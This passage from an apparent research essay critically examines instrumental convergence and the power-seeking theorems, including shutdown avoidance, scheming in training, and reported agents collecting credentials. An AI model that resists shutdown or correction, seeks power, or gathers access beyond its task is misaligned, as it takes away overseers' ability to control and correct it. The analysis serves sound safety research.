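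Logicians could know which premise was false without knowing what to replace it with. Ernst Zermelo allowed a condition to pick out members only from a set that already exists. John von Neumann let R exist as a "class", but one that cannot be a member of anything. Russell sorted things into levels, so that a condition can apply only to things on a single level. These repairs all block the contradiction, but they give different accounts of which collections exist. Frege's derivation of arithmetic also still works if one replaces law V with the axiom that two collections have the same number of members exactly when their members can be paired off. The logician Dana Scott wrote that the paradox is "not to be regarded as a disaster", and called what it shows about all-inclusive collections an interesting result.

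Russell showed that a condition can be easy to understand even though no set corresponds to it. We might learn something similar about final goals from a failed instrumental convergence argument. There may be nothing in a language model that fits the phrase "what this agent ultimately wants", even though the phrase is easy to understand and it is natural to assume that every agent has something that fits it.

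The resemblance to Russell's paradox is loose, though, because a language model could have a final goal without contradiction. If a particular model has none, "the model's final goal" is more like "the present King of France", Russell's example of a description that fits nobody. France could have had a king, and some future training method could give a model a final goal. Russell's paradox should still make us less willing to infer that something fits a description just because the description is clear. We have to examine the model to find out whether it has a final goal.

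It is also unclear how surprising R's nonexistence should be. A village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves can't exist, for the same reason that R can't, but this never troubled mathematicians. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine explained the difference by saying that people had "an overwhelming presumption" that the set existed and no such presumption about the barber. The encyclopedia entry describes this appeal to habits of thought as unilluminating, and some logicians think the two cases are much more alike than Quine allowed.

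Quine's remark suggests that how much people learn from a failed argument depends on how much they relied on its premises. Someone who was sure that any capable agent would seek power would have to give up an important belief if language-model agents didn't seek it. Thorstad would have much less to give up, because he never accepted the premises in a form strong enough to predict catastrophe.

### Heaps and agents

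The oldest of these paradoxes is about vague words. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. It follows that two grains don't make a heap, that three don't, and eventually that a million don't. The paradox is called the sorites, after the Greek word for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* lists "bald", "tall" and "old" as other words that cause the same problem.

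The assumption that a system either is or isn't goal-directed may also be mistaken. Soares's blender could become an apple-seeking machine through a long series of small improvements, and it would be hard to identify the one that gave it a goal. If so, people who expect a yes or no when they ask whether a language-model agent is goal-directed may be relying on a boundary that nobody has defined. Researchers have proposed graded measures instead.

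But this reasoning works only for a series of small steps in which no single step seems to matter, as with heights or grains of wheat. It is a factual question whether the differences between AI systems form such a series. They might not, because some ability that matters a great deal to pursuing goals might arrive all at once.

A word with a blurred boundary can still be useful. People talk about heaps successfully, and a million grains are a heap whatever we say about forty. Similarly, an instrumental convergence argument could still apply to clear cases of goal-directedness. Some philosophers also hold that vague words have perfectly sharp boundaries whose location we can't know. If they are right, adding one particular grain turns a collection into a heap, and goal-directedness could have a similarly sharp threshold. Most people find this view implausible, as even its supporters grant,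 but the heap paradox alone doesn't refute it. The paradox therefore doesn't prove that goal-directedness comes in degrees.

### Which premise to blame

A failed prediction is harder to learn from than a contradiction, because it usually depends on many premises. Suppose that before anyone had tested a language-model agent, someone had argued that it would probably seek power, for these reasons:

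- Power would help to achieve most final goals.
- The agent is goal-directed.
- It has final goals, and we can treat them as a random draw from all the possible ones.
- It is able to notice and take opportunities to gain power.
- Nothing else it values, and nothing it learned in training, outweighs the benefit.

If the agent then does not seek power, something in this list is probably wrong. The argument concluded only that power-seeking was likely, so one exception could be due to chance, but chance becomes a less plausible explanation after many agents have passed up many opportunities. The agent's restraint does not show which item is wrong. An agent too weak to take its opportunities would behave the same way as one with no final goals, but inaction caused by weakness would not be evidence about the agent's goals.

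The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes. In his example, light should travel faster in water than in air if it is a stream of particles, as Newton's followers believed, and slower in water if it is a wave. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds and found that light travels faster in air. Duhem denied that this refuted the particle theory, as many people thought it had, because the prediction also relied on assumptions about how water and air act on the particles. The experiment showed only that there was "at least one error" among all the premises. He thought that physicists could have kept the particles and changed the other assumptions if they had considered it worth the effort.

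Scientists are sometimes right to protect a theory in this way. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed from the predictions, so astronomers later proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. But Vulcan did not exist, and this time the mechanics was wrong. Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually provided a satisfactory explanation.

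A defender of the instrumental convergence argument might say that today's agents are too weak to seek power, or that training is suppressing the tendency. The agents' restraint can't confirm either explanation, because both were proposed to explain it. Each needs a separate check, as when astronomers proposed Neptune and Vulcan to explain irregularities in planetary orbits, then searched for both planets and found only Neptune. If weakness is the reason, agents should fail even when taking power is easy and someone has asked them to do it. The training explanation can be tested in situations that the training didn't cover. Someone who instead blames the assumption that agents have final goals also needs a separate check. They should be able to say what, besides the absence of power-seeking, we would find in an agent's behaviour or inside the model if it had no final goal.

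Duhem's point does not make every way of saving a theory equally reasonable. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that people who draw dramatic conclusions from it confuse what logic permits with what is reasonable. Logic alone may let us keep any theory by changing something else, but ordinary standards of scientific reasoning rule out many of those changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that these standards are themselves among the beliefs we might revise, so Laudan cannot simply take them for granted.

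Laudan's standards will probably do for a dispute about AI, since neither side proposes to rewrite the rules of evidence. Quine's description of how people revise their beliefs is more worrying. He thought we protect our most central beliefs and give up the ones we care about least. Both sides could therefore see an agent that doesn't seek power as confirming their view. A defender of instrumental convergence will be inclined to blame the agent's lack of ability, while a critic who always disliked talk of final goals will be inclined to blame the assumption that the agent has them.

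Critics can also attack a premise directly, without waiting for a prediction to fail. Nora Belrose, a critic of a counting argument for "scheming" (behaving well in training in order to gain power later), takes this approach. She says that anyone who agrees that the principle of indifference is invalid can stop there, because the counting argument has already failed. Her attack on "goal realism", roughly the view that a goal is a real thing inside a system that causes its behaviour, is for people who still hope to save the argument.

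She thinks the most plausible way to save the argument combines goal realism with the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version of indifference, which assigns equal probability only to the most explanatorily basic possibilities. If goals explain behaviour, it is natural to assign the probabilities to goals. This analysis separates two suspect premises that a failed prediction would not distinguish. It also shows that they are not entirely independent, since a defender may need the claim about goals to justify applying indifference to them.

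### When the prediction might come true after all

The core of Russell's contradiction is a theorem of pure logic, so a mathematician who rejected law V because of it could be certain that the law would never have to come back. Bertrand's three answers will likewise always disagree. By contrast, the claim that language-model agents don't seek power is empirical. It concerns systems that companies replace every few months, and some of the evidence already counts against it. For example, the Hugging Face agents collected credentials without a clear idea of what they would do with them. Someone who rejects an assumption about AI because today's agents don't seek power might therefore have to reconsider after the next release.

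This would be a serious weakness if the only reason to reject the assumptions were that the agents do not seek power. But an assumption can be wrong even when a prediction based on it comes true. Astronomers used Newton's mechanics, which is strictly false, to work out where to look for Neptune. They found it because the error in Newton's mechanics makes almost no difference that far from the Sun.

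Power-seeking could appear in the same way. If an agent took over administrator accounts purely out of a habit it had learned in training, people who had predicted power-seeking would say they were right, and they would be right about the behaviour. But the agent might have no final goal. Engineers who took the incident as proof that it had one could spend a long time trying to find and replace a goal that didn't exist.

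## How the theorems depend on the distribution of reward functions

One of the suspect premises was that an agent's final goals are like a random draw from all possible goals. The power-seeking theorems are the best place to examine this premise because they define "most goals" precisely enough to count them. The theorems are mathematically correct, but a count of goals can predict an agent's behavior only when combined with an assumption about how likely each goal is. Much of the dispute about the theorems is about that assumption.

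### Visits, power and permutations

The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Critics usually discuss the 2021 conference version.

The paper separates what an agent can do from what it wants. A *visit distribution* is a list with one entry per state, which records how often an agent following a particular policy will be in that state, with later visits discounted by γ as before. For a policy that leads through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the list is

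e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

where e(s) has a 1 in the place for state s and 0 everywhere else. For the coffee robot, with γ at 0.9, the lists are:

| Policy | Desk | Kitchen | Coffee delivered | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Switch off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

To get a policy's value, we multiply each entry in its list by the reward for that state and add the results. The lists don't depend on the rewards. The office determines which lists are available, and the robot chooses among them based on its goal. So the set of lists available from a state is a good description of the agent's options there.

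Turner and colleagues then define the power of a state as

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, and V* is the value of the best policy from state s under R. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is over reward functions, so calculating it requires choosing a probability distribution over them.

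Changing the distribution of reward functions can reverse which state has more power. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in state S for good, or enter a room from which it can go to A or B and stay there. If the reward for each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the power at S is its average reward, 1/2. From the room, the agent can choose whichever of A and B has the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so the room gives more power. But if S always has a reward of 1 and the other states always have 0, S has a power of 1 and the room has none. Turner and colleagues make this point themselves, using a dead-end state in their own example.

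Turner and colleagues therefore used permutations to make a comparison that doesn't rely on one favoured distribution. A permutation relabels the states so that they swap rewards. Applying it to a whole distribution produces a new distribution with the same probabilities attached to different states. They say that one quantity is larger than another for "most" distributions if, for every starting distribution, at least as many of its permuted versions make the first quantity larger as make it smaller. They compare this to a vote in which each permuted version has one ballot.

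Their two main results use this definition. The one about options applies when the visit distributions available from one state include a relabelled copy of all the worthwhile ones available from another. Most distributions over reward functions then give the first state at least as much power as the second. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is also optimal for most of them. The proof finds a swap that turns every distribution favouring the smaller set into one favouring the larger set. Since the swap never turns two distributions into the same one, at least as many distributions favour the larger set as the smaller.

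This result holds at any discount rate, but the copies have to match exactly, which is rare. The example with S, A and B doesn't qualify, because S is one step away and A is two.

The other result covers many more environments. It concerns agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future, so reward collected along the way makes no difference. For most distributions, such an agent will prefer to end up in a larger set of final states or loops than in a smaller one. It will also tend not to remain in any one final state if it has several to choose from. Shutdown is a state that an agent can't leave, so Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, moving into a ghost ends the game, while moving away leaves thousands of endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour surviving, though few of them resemble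 the game's real score.

This is not true by definition, because seeking power can be a waste of time even on these terms. In an example from the paper's appendix, one route gives access to three final states and another leads more directly to two of the same three. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the first route leads to a power of 3/4 and the second to 2/3. But the first is worth taking only if the extra state is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time.

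The results also don't cover everything people worry about. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else.

### Two goals out of three

In the same small example, suppose there are only three goals, with rewards for S, A and B of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An agent with the first goal shuts down, and an agent with either of the others enters the room, so the agent avoids shutdown under two of the three goals.

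Now suppose that training nearly always produces the first goal. It does so 95% of the time, and produces each of the others 2.5% of the time. Shuffling the three final states gives three different distributions:

| Distribution | Goal favours S | Goal favours A | Goal favours B | Chance of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that training produces | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| The same with S and A swapped | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
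| The same with S and B swapped | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% | 97.5% |

The theorem holds because two of the three distributions favor avoiding shutdown. (The formal definition also permutes rewards across the starting point and the room, which adds distributions to the count but doesn't change which choice most of them favor.) Yet the trained agent shuts down 19 times out of 20, because it has the distribution in the top row. Nobody built the agents described in the rows below it.

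The theorem holds for every distribution, but the choice of distribution still matters. The theorem guarantees its conclusion only for a majority of the shuffled versions of a distribution, and the real one may be in the minority. The exception is a distribution that looks the same after every shuffle. It has only one version, so if it is the real distribution, the conclusion must hold for the actual agent. For example, if all three goals are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown two times out of three.

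So the forecast comes from assuming that training treats all the states alike. This is the principle of indifference again, and it has the same weakness as in Bertrand's chord problem. Tarsney writes that results which depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals. Complete symmetry between shutting down and staying on is such an assumption for any machine that somebody has tried to make safe.

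Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting every shuffled version once is a choice, and that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others. They say that without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking. They add that we do have other information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find a version without bad incentives.

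Turner (2022) is bolder in the abstract of his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, where he writes that the theorems suggest that since most goals conflict with ours, "the agent would very probably resist correction". He infers the probability that an agent has such a goal from the number of such goals. That inference is hard to reconcile with his later argument that nobody can forecast bad outcomes without some view of how an AI selects its plans.

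*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) points out that the theorems make almost no assumptions about the people who build the agent, which it calls "designer neutrality". But we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. Thorstad argues that if the results only describe what happens when nobody exercises judgement, they show at most that judgement is needed. He accepts that choosing good rewards might be very difficult, but that would need a separate argument.

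If language-model agents do not seek power, the theorem still holds. We would be in the top row of the table, and the mistake would be having expected training to distribute its results evenly across the rows.

### One shutdown state or ten

The count also depends on how finely the model divides up the world. S could be split into ten states, S₁ to S₁₀, that differ only in a detail nobody cares about, such as the colour of a small light on the machine's case, which the agent picks as it shuts down. There are then twelve final states, and shutting down is optimal for ten of the twelve goals that reward exactly one of them. The majority is reversed, though the machine is just as dangerous as before.

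The effect is the same when rewards are evenly spread. The highest of twelve independent reward draws belongs to one of the ten shutdown states with probability 10/12, so the agent's chance of avoiding shutdown falls from 2/3 to 1/6.

It matters that the agent can choose the colour. If the colour were picked at random, the value of shutting down would be the average of ten rewards, which is usually close to 1/2. With evenly spread rewards, the better of A and B would beat that average about 74% of the time. If the light were always green, the other nine colours would be irrelevant, and the better of A and B would again beat shutting down two times out of three.

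Defenders can reasonably answer that perhaps we should count only the differences an agent can bring about. A machine that is off controls nothing, so a running machine can bring about far more of them. This answer works if the agent can only choose between stopping now and carrying on, but it works less well if the agent can act first and shut down afterwards. A robot that can tidy the office, write a report or paint the door before switching itself off can choose among many shutdown states, which a model with a single "off" state leaves out.

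We could reasonably require the ten colours to get the same reward, since nobody could care about them, and the count would then return to two out of three. But permutations shuffle rewards among states regardless of what the states are like, so if we forbid some of the shuffles, we are starting to describe the goals that a real agent would have.

Thorstad develops this point with his Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave once it enters, but where it can move from any state to any other in one step. Dreamland is big enough to contain a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem, most distributions favour entering it. If every state in Dreamland is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, the agent may refuse to shut down but will willingly count sheep forever.

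Turner and colleagues could accept this conclusion, but then teaching agents about Dreamland would easily remedy the danger they identified. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much the same and would value them about equally. Thorstad is very sympathetic to that reply. But if an agent treats Dreamland like a single shutdown state, its behaviour doesn't follow the number of states, and the original conclusion about shutdown relied on that number.

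A defender might do better to say that nobody wants an agent that cares about sheep. Companies build agents to fix software and book flights, so the goals they instil will concern the outside world, and Dreamland won't help achieve them. This seems to me to describe the industry accurately, and it explains why Dreamland wouldn't work as a safety measure. But it is a claim about which goals developers are likely to produce, and a defender who relies on it must also consider that developers try to make agents that stop when told to.

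### Whether the goals could easily have been different

Thorstad objects that we learn little about an agent's behaviour by shuffling its values. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3, two states in one room at 2 each, and two states in another room at 1 each. It will shut down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, we get an agent that would enter the second room instead, and most swaps have a similar result. But the swapped values don't affect the first agent's decision.

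Thorstad himself gives the best reply, which is that permutations measure how easily an agent's goals could have been different. If most of the alternative goals would have made an agent resist shutdown, the agent seems to want shutdown only by luck. A slightly different design or training environment could have given it one of those other goals. A company that trains many such agents should then expect many of them to avoid shutdown, even if the one we are considering does not.

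Thorstad answers with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who thinks robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible. Perhaps a few people are like that, but Thorstad doesn't believe he narrowly escaped being one of them. He could also blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his values over the four options would make him a criminal, but adding crimes to the list doesn't make him any more likely to have become one.

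The example is convincing because we know a fair amount about how people acquire their values. A small change in someone's childhood would not swap the value they place on kindness with the value they place on robbery. Thorstad needs a similar fact about machines, and he admits that the reply is hard to assess in a model that leaves out training. He thinks an intelligent agent with reasonably good training data would reliably learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. He may be right, but this is an assumption about training, and so is the reply.

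Swapping two outcomes is a small change when training gives the agent no reason to tell them apart, and a large one when training has contrasted them thousands of times. Two later papers partly incorporate training into the mathematics.

### Agents that can be pointed at different targets

Real agents rarely find the best possible policy, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the requirement of optimality. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as a reward function, can redirect the agent from one kind of outcome to another.

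Their first example has the same shape as S, A and B. Pac-Man can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If he values these at 10, 5 and 0 and picks the outcome he values most, he dies. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes him survive, so for each setting that leads to death there are two that lead to survival.

Picking the best outcome is one retargetable procedure. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only if the number is 1. Choosing an outcome at random is also trivially retargetable, because survival is more likely whatever the setting. A "stubborn" procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, since no setting changes what it does.

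The general theorem applies when each setting that leads to outcome set A can be matched with *n* shuffled versions of it that lead to outcome set B, and no shuffled version is matched with more than one setting. Then, among the shuffled versions of any setting, those that lead to B outnumber those that lead to A by at least *n* to 1.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects keys, swords and other treasure. They imagine a training algorithm that rewards an agent for each item it holds at the end. The first room has a key but no sword. If the key is worth more than the sword, the agent may stay there. Swapping the two rewards can make it leave, but only if the algorithm explores well enough to find the sword. An older algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so changing the rewards could not have made it leave. A later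 algorithm called Go-Explore explores better and should be easier to redirect.

They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that once training methods are good enough, they will produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world. They also argue that the agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn such complicated sequences of actions. This explanation is less persuasive for agents that can spend days coordinating an attack on another company.

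The theorem still depends on how we describe the agent's target, and different descriptions can give opposite tendencies in the same game. Suppose that the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it goes down the ladder. If a procedure's settings attach rewards to *moves*, most settings will lead the player to choose one of the other four moves and die. Most settings will lead it down the ladder if they attach rewards to *outcomes*, because the player can reach more outcomes by surviving.

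The theorem still depends on counting settings. In a footnote to the simplest form of their result, Turner and Tadepalli set aside the question of which settings are plausible. The general form can exclude some settings, but the rest count equally. They state that the results would not be worrying if the AI were aligned with human interests, and would not apply if its decisions were not retargetable.

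A language-model agent is highly retargetable, since a new prompt gives it a new task. People can therefore also direct it to shut down, as Google DeepMind's researchers did by giving Gemini clear enough instructions. Retargetability may explain why there are so many dangerous settings, but how often anyone will choose one depends on the people who write the prompts and design the training.

### Goals that fit the training

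Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the objection that training shapes an agent's goals. They consider only the reward functions under which everything the agent did in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set.

Their illustration is CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour perfectly. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

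Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from this situation, including shutdown, appeared in its training. Shuffling the rewards for these new states can't conflict with anything the agent did before, so every shuffled goal is still in the set.

The rest of the proof is short. Suppose that the agent's goal makes shutting down the best choice. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas it can return to certain other states again and again. If it cares enough about the future, those repeated visits are together worth more than one visit. Shutdown could then be the best choice only if its reward is higher than the reward for any such state. Now exchange the two rewards. The agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, and gets the lower one, once, by shutting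 down, so it stays on. If there are *n* states that it can revisit in this way, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* different partners that favour avoiding it. The proportion of goals that avoid shutdown is therefore at least

n / (n + 1)

With two such states it is two thirds, as for A and B, and with nine it is 90%.

This is an improvement because it no longer counts goals that training has ruled out. Krakovna and Kramar also list their assumptions and say they would like others to investigate how likely these are to hold. They assume that the agent learns a goal in training, though whether language models do so is a separate question. They also assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that no reward is negative, and that the agent gives a lot of weight to the future. Finally, they assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training,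 and that training is equally likely to pick any of the goals compatible with it.

Rewarding the agent only once for shutting down also makes a difference. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that has shut down keeps receiving the reward for that state forever.

The most doubtful assumption is that the goal is chosen at random. This assumes that the agent has learned nothing about unfamiliar states. A model that had stopped when told to in ten thousand varied situations would be no more likely to stop in the next one as a result, if that one was new in the required sense. But trained networks often generalize to new cases, even when counting parameter settings makes that look unlikely.

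CoinRun is evidence against the assumption that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. By the formal definition, that set contains far more than the two goals in the illustration. It includes goals that reward standing next to some arbitrary wall in a level the agent has never seen. If training had picked at random, the agent would probably have headed for some such place. Instead, it followed a simple pattern from its training and ran to the end of the level, although this was the wrong generalisation.

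If training favours some compatible goals over others, it could favour the dangerous ones, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues. A system with misaligned goals of wide scope would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards in training, which would reinforce those goals. On this account, a random draw would underestimate the danger.

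Joe Carlsmith raises the opposite possibility in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Humans may seek power because evolution often selected for it directly. Evolution wasn't trying to prevent power-seeking, and if someone actively tries, it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways across a wide enough range of situations. Carlsmith still expects systems that plan strategically in pursuit of bad objectives to have some incentive to seek power by default. Both possibilities concern how training works, and neither changes the number of compatible goals.

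Aaron Kingsley Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, observes that Krakovna and Kramar replace one idealisation with another. Earlier theorems assumed optimal policies, and theirs assumes that the agent acquires some goal compatible with its training. Clark tries to do without a distribution. If a goal takes time to achieve, and the agent regards the goal as settled, then a person who might shut the agent down early lowers its chance of success. This holds whatever the goal is, so the argument doesn't require knowing how likely different goals are. But Clark concedes that because the argument gives only the direction of an incentive and not its size, it doesn't yield a prediction. It also applies only to agents that have such goals.

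### What the distribution would be for a language model

At each step of an answer, a language model can either produce a marker that ends the text or continue. If we treat every finished text as a final state, stopping now leads to one such state, while continuing could lead to any of an enormous number. Nearly every way of reassigning rewards among finished texts therefore favours continuing. Yet models regularly stop, usually in sensible places, because they learned from texts that end and from raters who dislike overlong answers.

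This doesn't refute any theorem, and ending an answer is not much like being switched off. A defender could also say that models have had more practice at ending answers than at almost anything else, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's result is about unfamiliar situations. But it does show that the results of training can be far from evenly distributed. To predict what a model will do in a real shutdown, we would need to know whether it treats the shutdown like the stopping points it already knows, and we can't learn that by counting the things it could do if it carried on.

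Several things could play the part of the distribution, and they answer different questions.

Varying the random seed is the closest match to the idea that an agent's goals could easily have been different. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Developers could train the same model many times with different seeds and see how much the results vary. If nearly all of the copies accepted shutdown, any one copy's acceptance would not be due to luck. But a full training run for a leading model costs far too much to repeat hundreds of times.

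Developers also make different choices about training data and how to score answers. This is the variation that matters for Thorstad's complaint about designers. It is also the least random, since each company chooses what it hopes will work and copies what worked elsewhere.

Prompts are much easier to study, because a company can find out what its users ask for and researchers can try thousands of requests on a finished model. But a distribution over prompts is mainly a distribution over assigned tasks. We could use it to estimate how often an agent will have a reason to resist interruption during a task, but not to learn whether the agent has goals of its own, which is what the supposition is about.

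The same model given the same prompt produces different outputs from one run to the next. Google DeepMind sampled this variation in its shutdown tests. The compliance rates are more useful than a count of permutations for predicting what Gemini will do under similar instructions, but nobody can infer a distribution over reward functions from them, because the same compliance could have several causes.

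None of the three theorem papers measures such a distribution for a language model. Clark mentions software called POWERplay, which measures incentives to seek power in small simulated worlds. But Turner and colleagues define power as an average over reward functions, so anyone who calculates it has to supply the distribution. In August 2026, Clark still called it an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

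Small agents would be a good place to start because they take little compute to train. Researchers could train several hundred copies of an agent on a simple game with different seeds, then put each copy in an unfamiliar part of the game where it can end the episode or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar's formula predicts that at least two thirds of the copies will carry on if there are two places to return to, and at least 90% if there are nine. The researchers could also replace the single ending with ten that differ only in colour and let the agent choose among them. If adding places to return to made more copies carry on, and adding endings made more of them stop, then counting states would be a fair guide to what training produces, at least in small games. If neither change had an effect, the agents would be following a learned pattern, which researchers could try to identify.

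## Whether goal-directedness is a matter of degree

Most of the theorems assume an agent that already has a goal. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal. Turner and colleagues' first results are about policies that are optimal for a goal, and Tarsney's random agents always choose the option with the highest expected utility. These assumptions don't describe an agent that pursues its goal for the first hour and then drifts, or one that pursues it only when someone reminds it.

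Soares treated wanting as a matter of degree, which seems the more natural way to think about language models. A model may persist in debugging a program but give up quickly on a search for evidence. If so, whether it is goal-directed has no clear yes-or-no answer, and we would do better to ask how strongly it pursues something, on which tasks, and for how long. An instrumental convergence argument would then need to include an estimate of how much power-seeking to expect at each degree of goal-directedness, and the usual versions don't.

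### A test that everything passes

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any system's behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function, so this property cannot be used to test whether a system has a goal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out his argument before answering it.

Take a creature that does nothing but twitch on the ground. For every possible history of the world so far, write down what the creature would do next. Then define a utility function from the list:

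U(history, act) = 1 if the creature would do that act after that history, and 0 otherwise

The creature gets the highest possible score at every moment, just by being itself. So does a rock.

This undermines Omohundro's argument about the traveller who drives in circles. The traveller may like the round trip. In Grace's example, someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The airline has not exploited this person, who wanted to visit Paris for a bit. Rational choice theory doesn't require people to value places rather than whole journeys.

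The claim that advanced AI will maximise expected utility therefore doesn't imply that it will be dangerous, because the twitching creature also maximises expected utility and threatens nobody. The argument needs another premise, that the system has preferences about how the world turns out and that resources help satisfy them. This may well be true of many agents, since companies reward them when the code runs or the test passes, and such training would soon eliminate an agent that ran in circles for its own sake. But theorems about rational choice don't establish this premise, so the argument depends on claims about training.

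### The force towards coherence

Grace accepts that a perfectly rational creature could spend its life twitching. She replies that we want to know what is *likely*, and that Shah's construction shows only that rationality doesn't completely rule out any behaviour, "which is hardly saying anything".

She also thinks it is a mistake to look only at behaviour. Imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is happy to stay there. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but we would expect the second to drive off eventually. Similarly, an outsider can always invent a utility function that fits what an agent does, but if the agent's real preferences conflict, it still has a reason to change.

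Her more realistic case is a shopping assistant. It buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. The assistant may simply like accepting offers, but if it prefers that its owner have money, and weighs that preference differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to become more consistent.

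Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. The agent might reform itself, its makers might select for consistency, or consistent agents might outcompete the others. She guesses that the result would usually resemble the original agent with less waste. For example, a creature that would trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on a rate within that range, such as twelve, and unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. She expects reform to make agents more goal-directed on average, because an agent that sometimes works for something and sometimes against it gets less done.

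It isn't clear how strong the pressure is. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes one reason for confidence in it. According to the post, no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is never better than some available alternative and sometimes worse. Arguments about exploiting inconsistent agents do reach a similar conclusion, but they need further assumptions, and the post says one of these is probably false. Grace herself notes that people have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She also concedes that the arguments don't obviously apply to a creature that has only behavioural tendencies and nothing like preferences.

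A language model might be like this. Its developers would still have reasons to correct it when it wasted their money, so the second kind of pressure could apply even if the first did not. But they would be making it consistent about what its developers want, which could produce an agent that is much better at finishing other people's tasks without giving it any goals of its own.

### How much a goal helps with prediction

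In her reply, Grace says that coherence makes agents *more* goal-directed, which requires a scale of goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in saying a system has a goal when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much assuming the goal improves our predictions.

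In their running example, a mouse observes whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right, then moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, and we want to know to what degree it is pursuing cheese.

We first need to know what pursuing cheese would look like, and we shouldn't assume that only a perfect mouse does it. So for each success rate a mouse could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the rule that achieves exactly that rate and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) For the mouse, every such rule has the form "go towards the cheese with probability q". We then choose the rule that best predicts the mouse, which has a q of 90%, and compare its predictions with those of pure chance:

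MEG = average of the sum, over all decisions, of [log q(choice) − log(1/number of options)]

Here q(choice) is the probability that the best rule gave to what the agent actually did. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the mouse's score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
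| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the 80% mouse and the perfect mouse are 0.19 and 0.69. These are the same quantities in different units.

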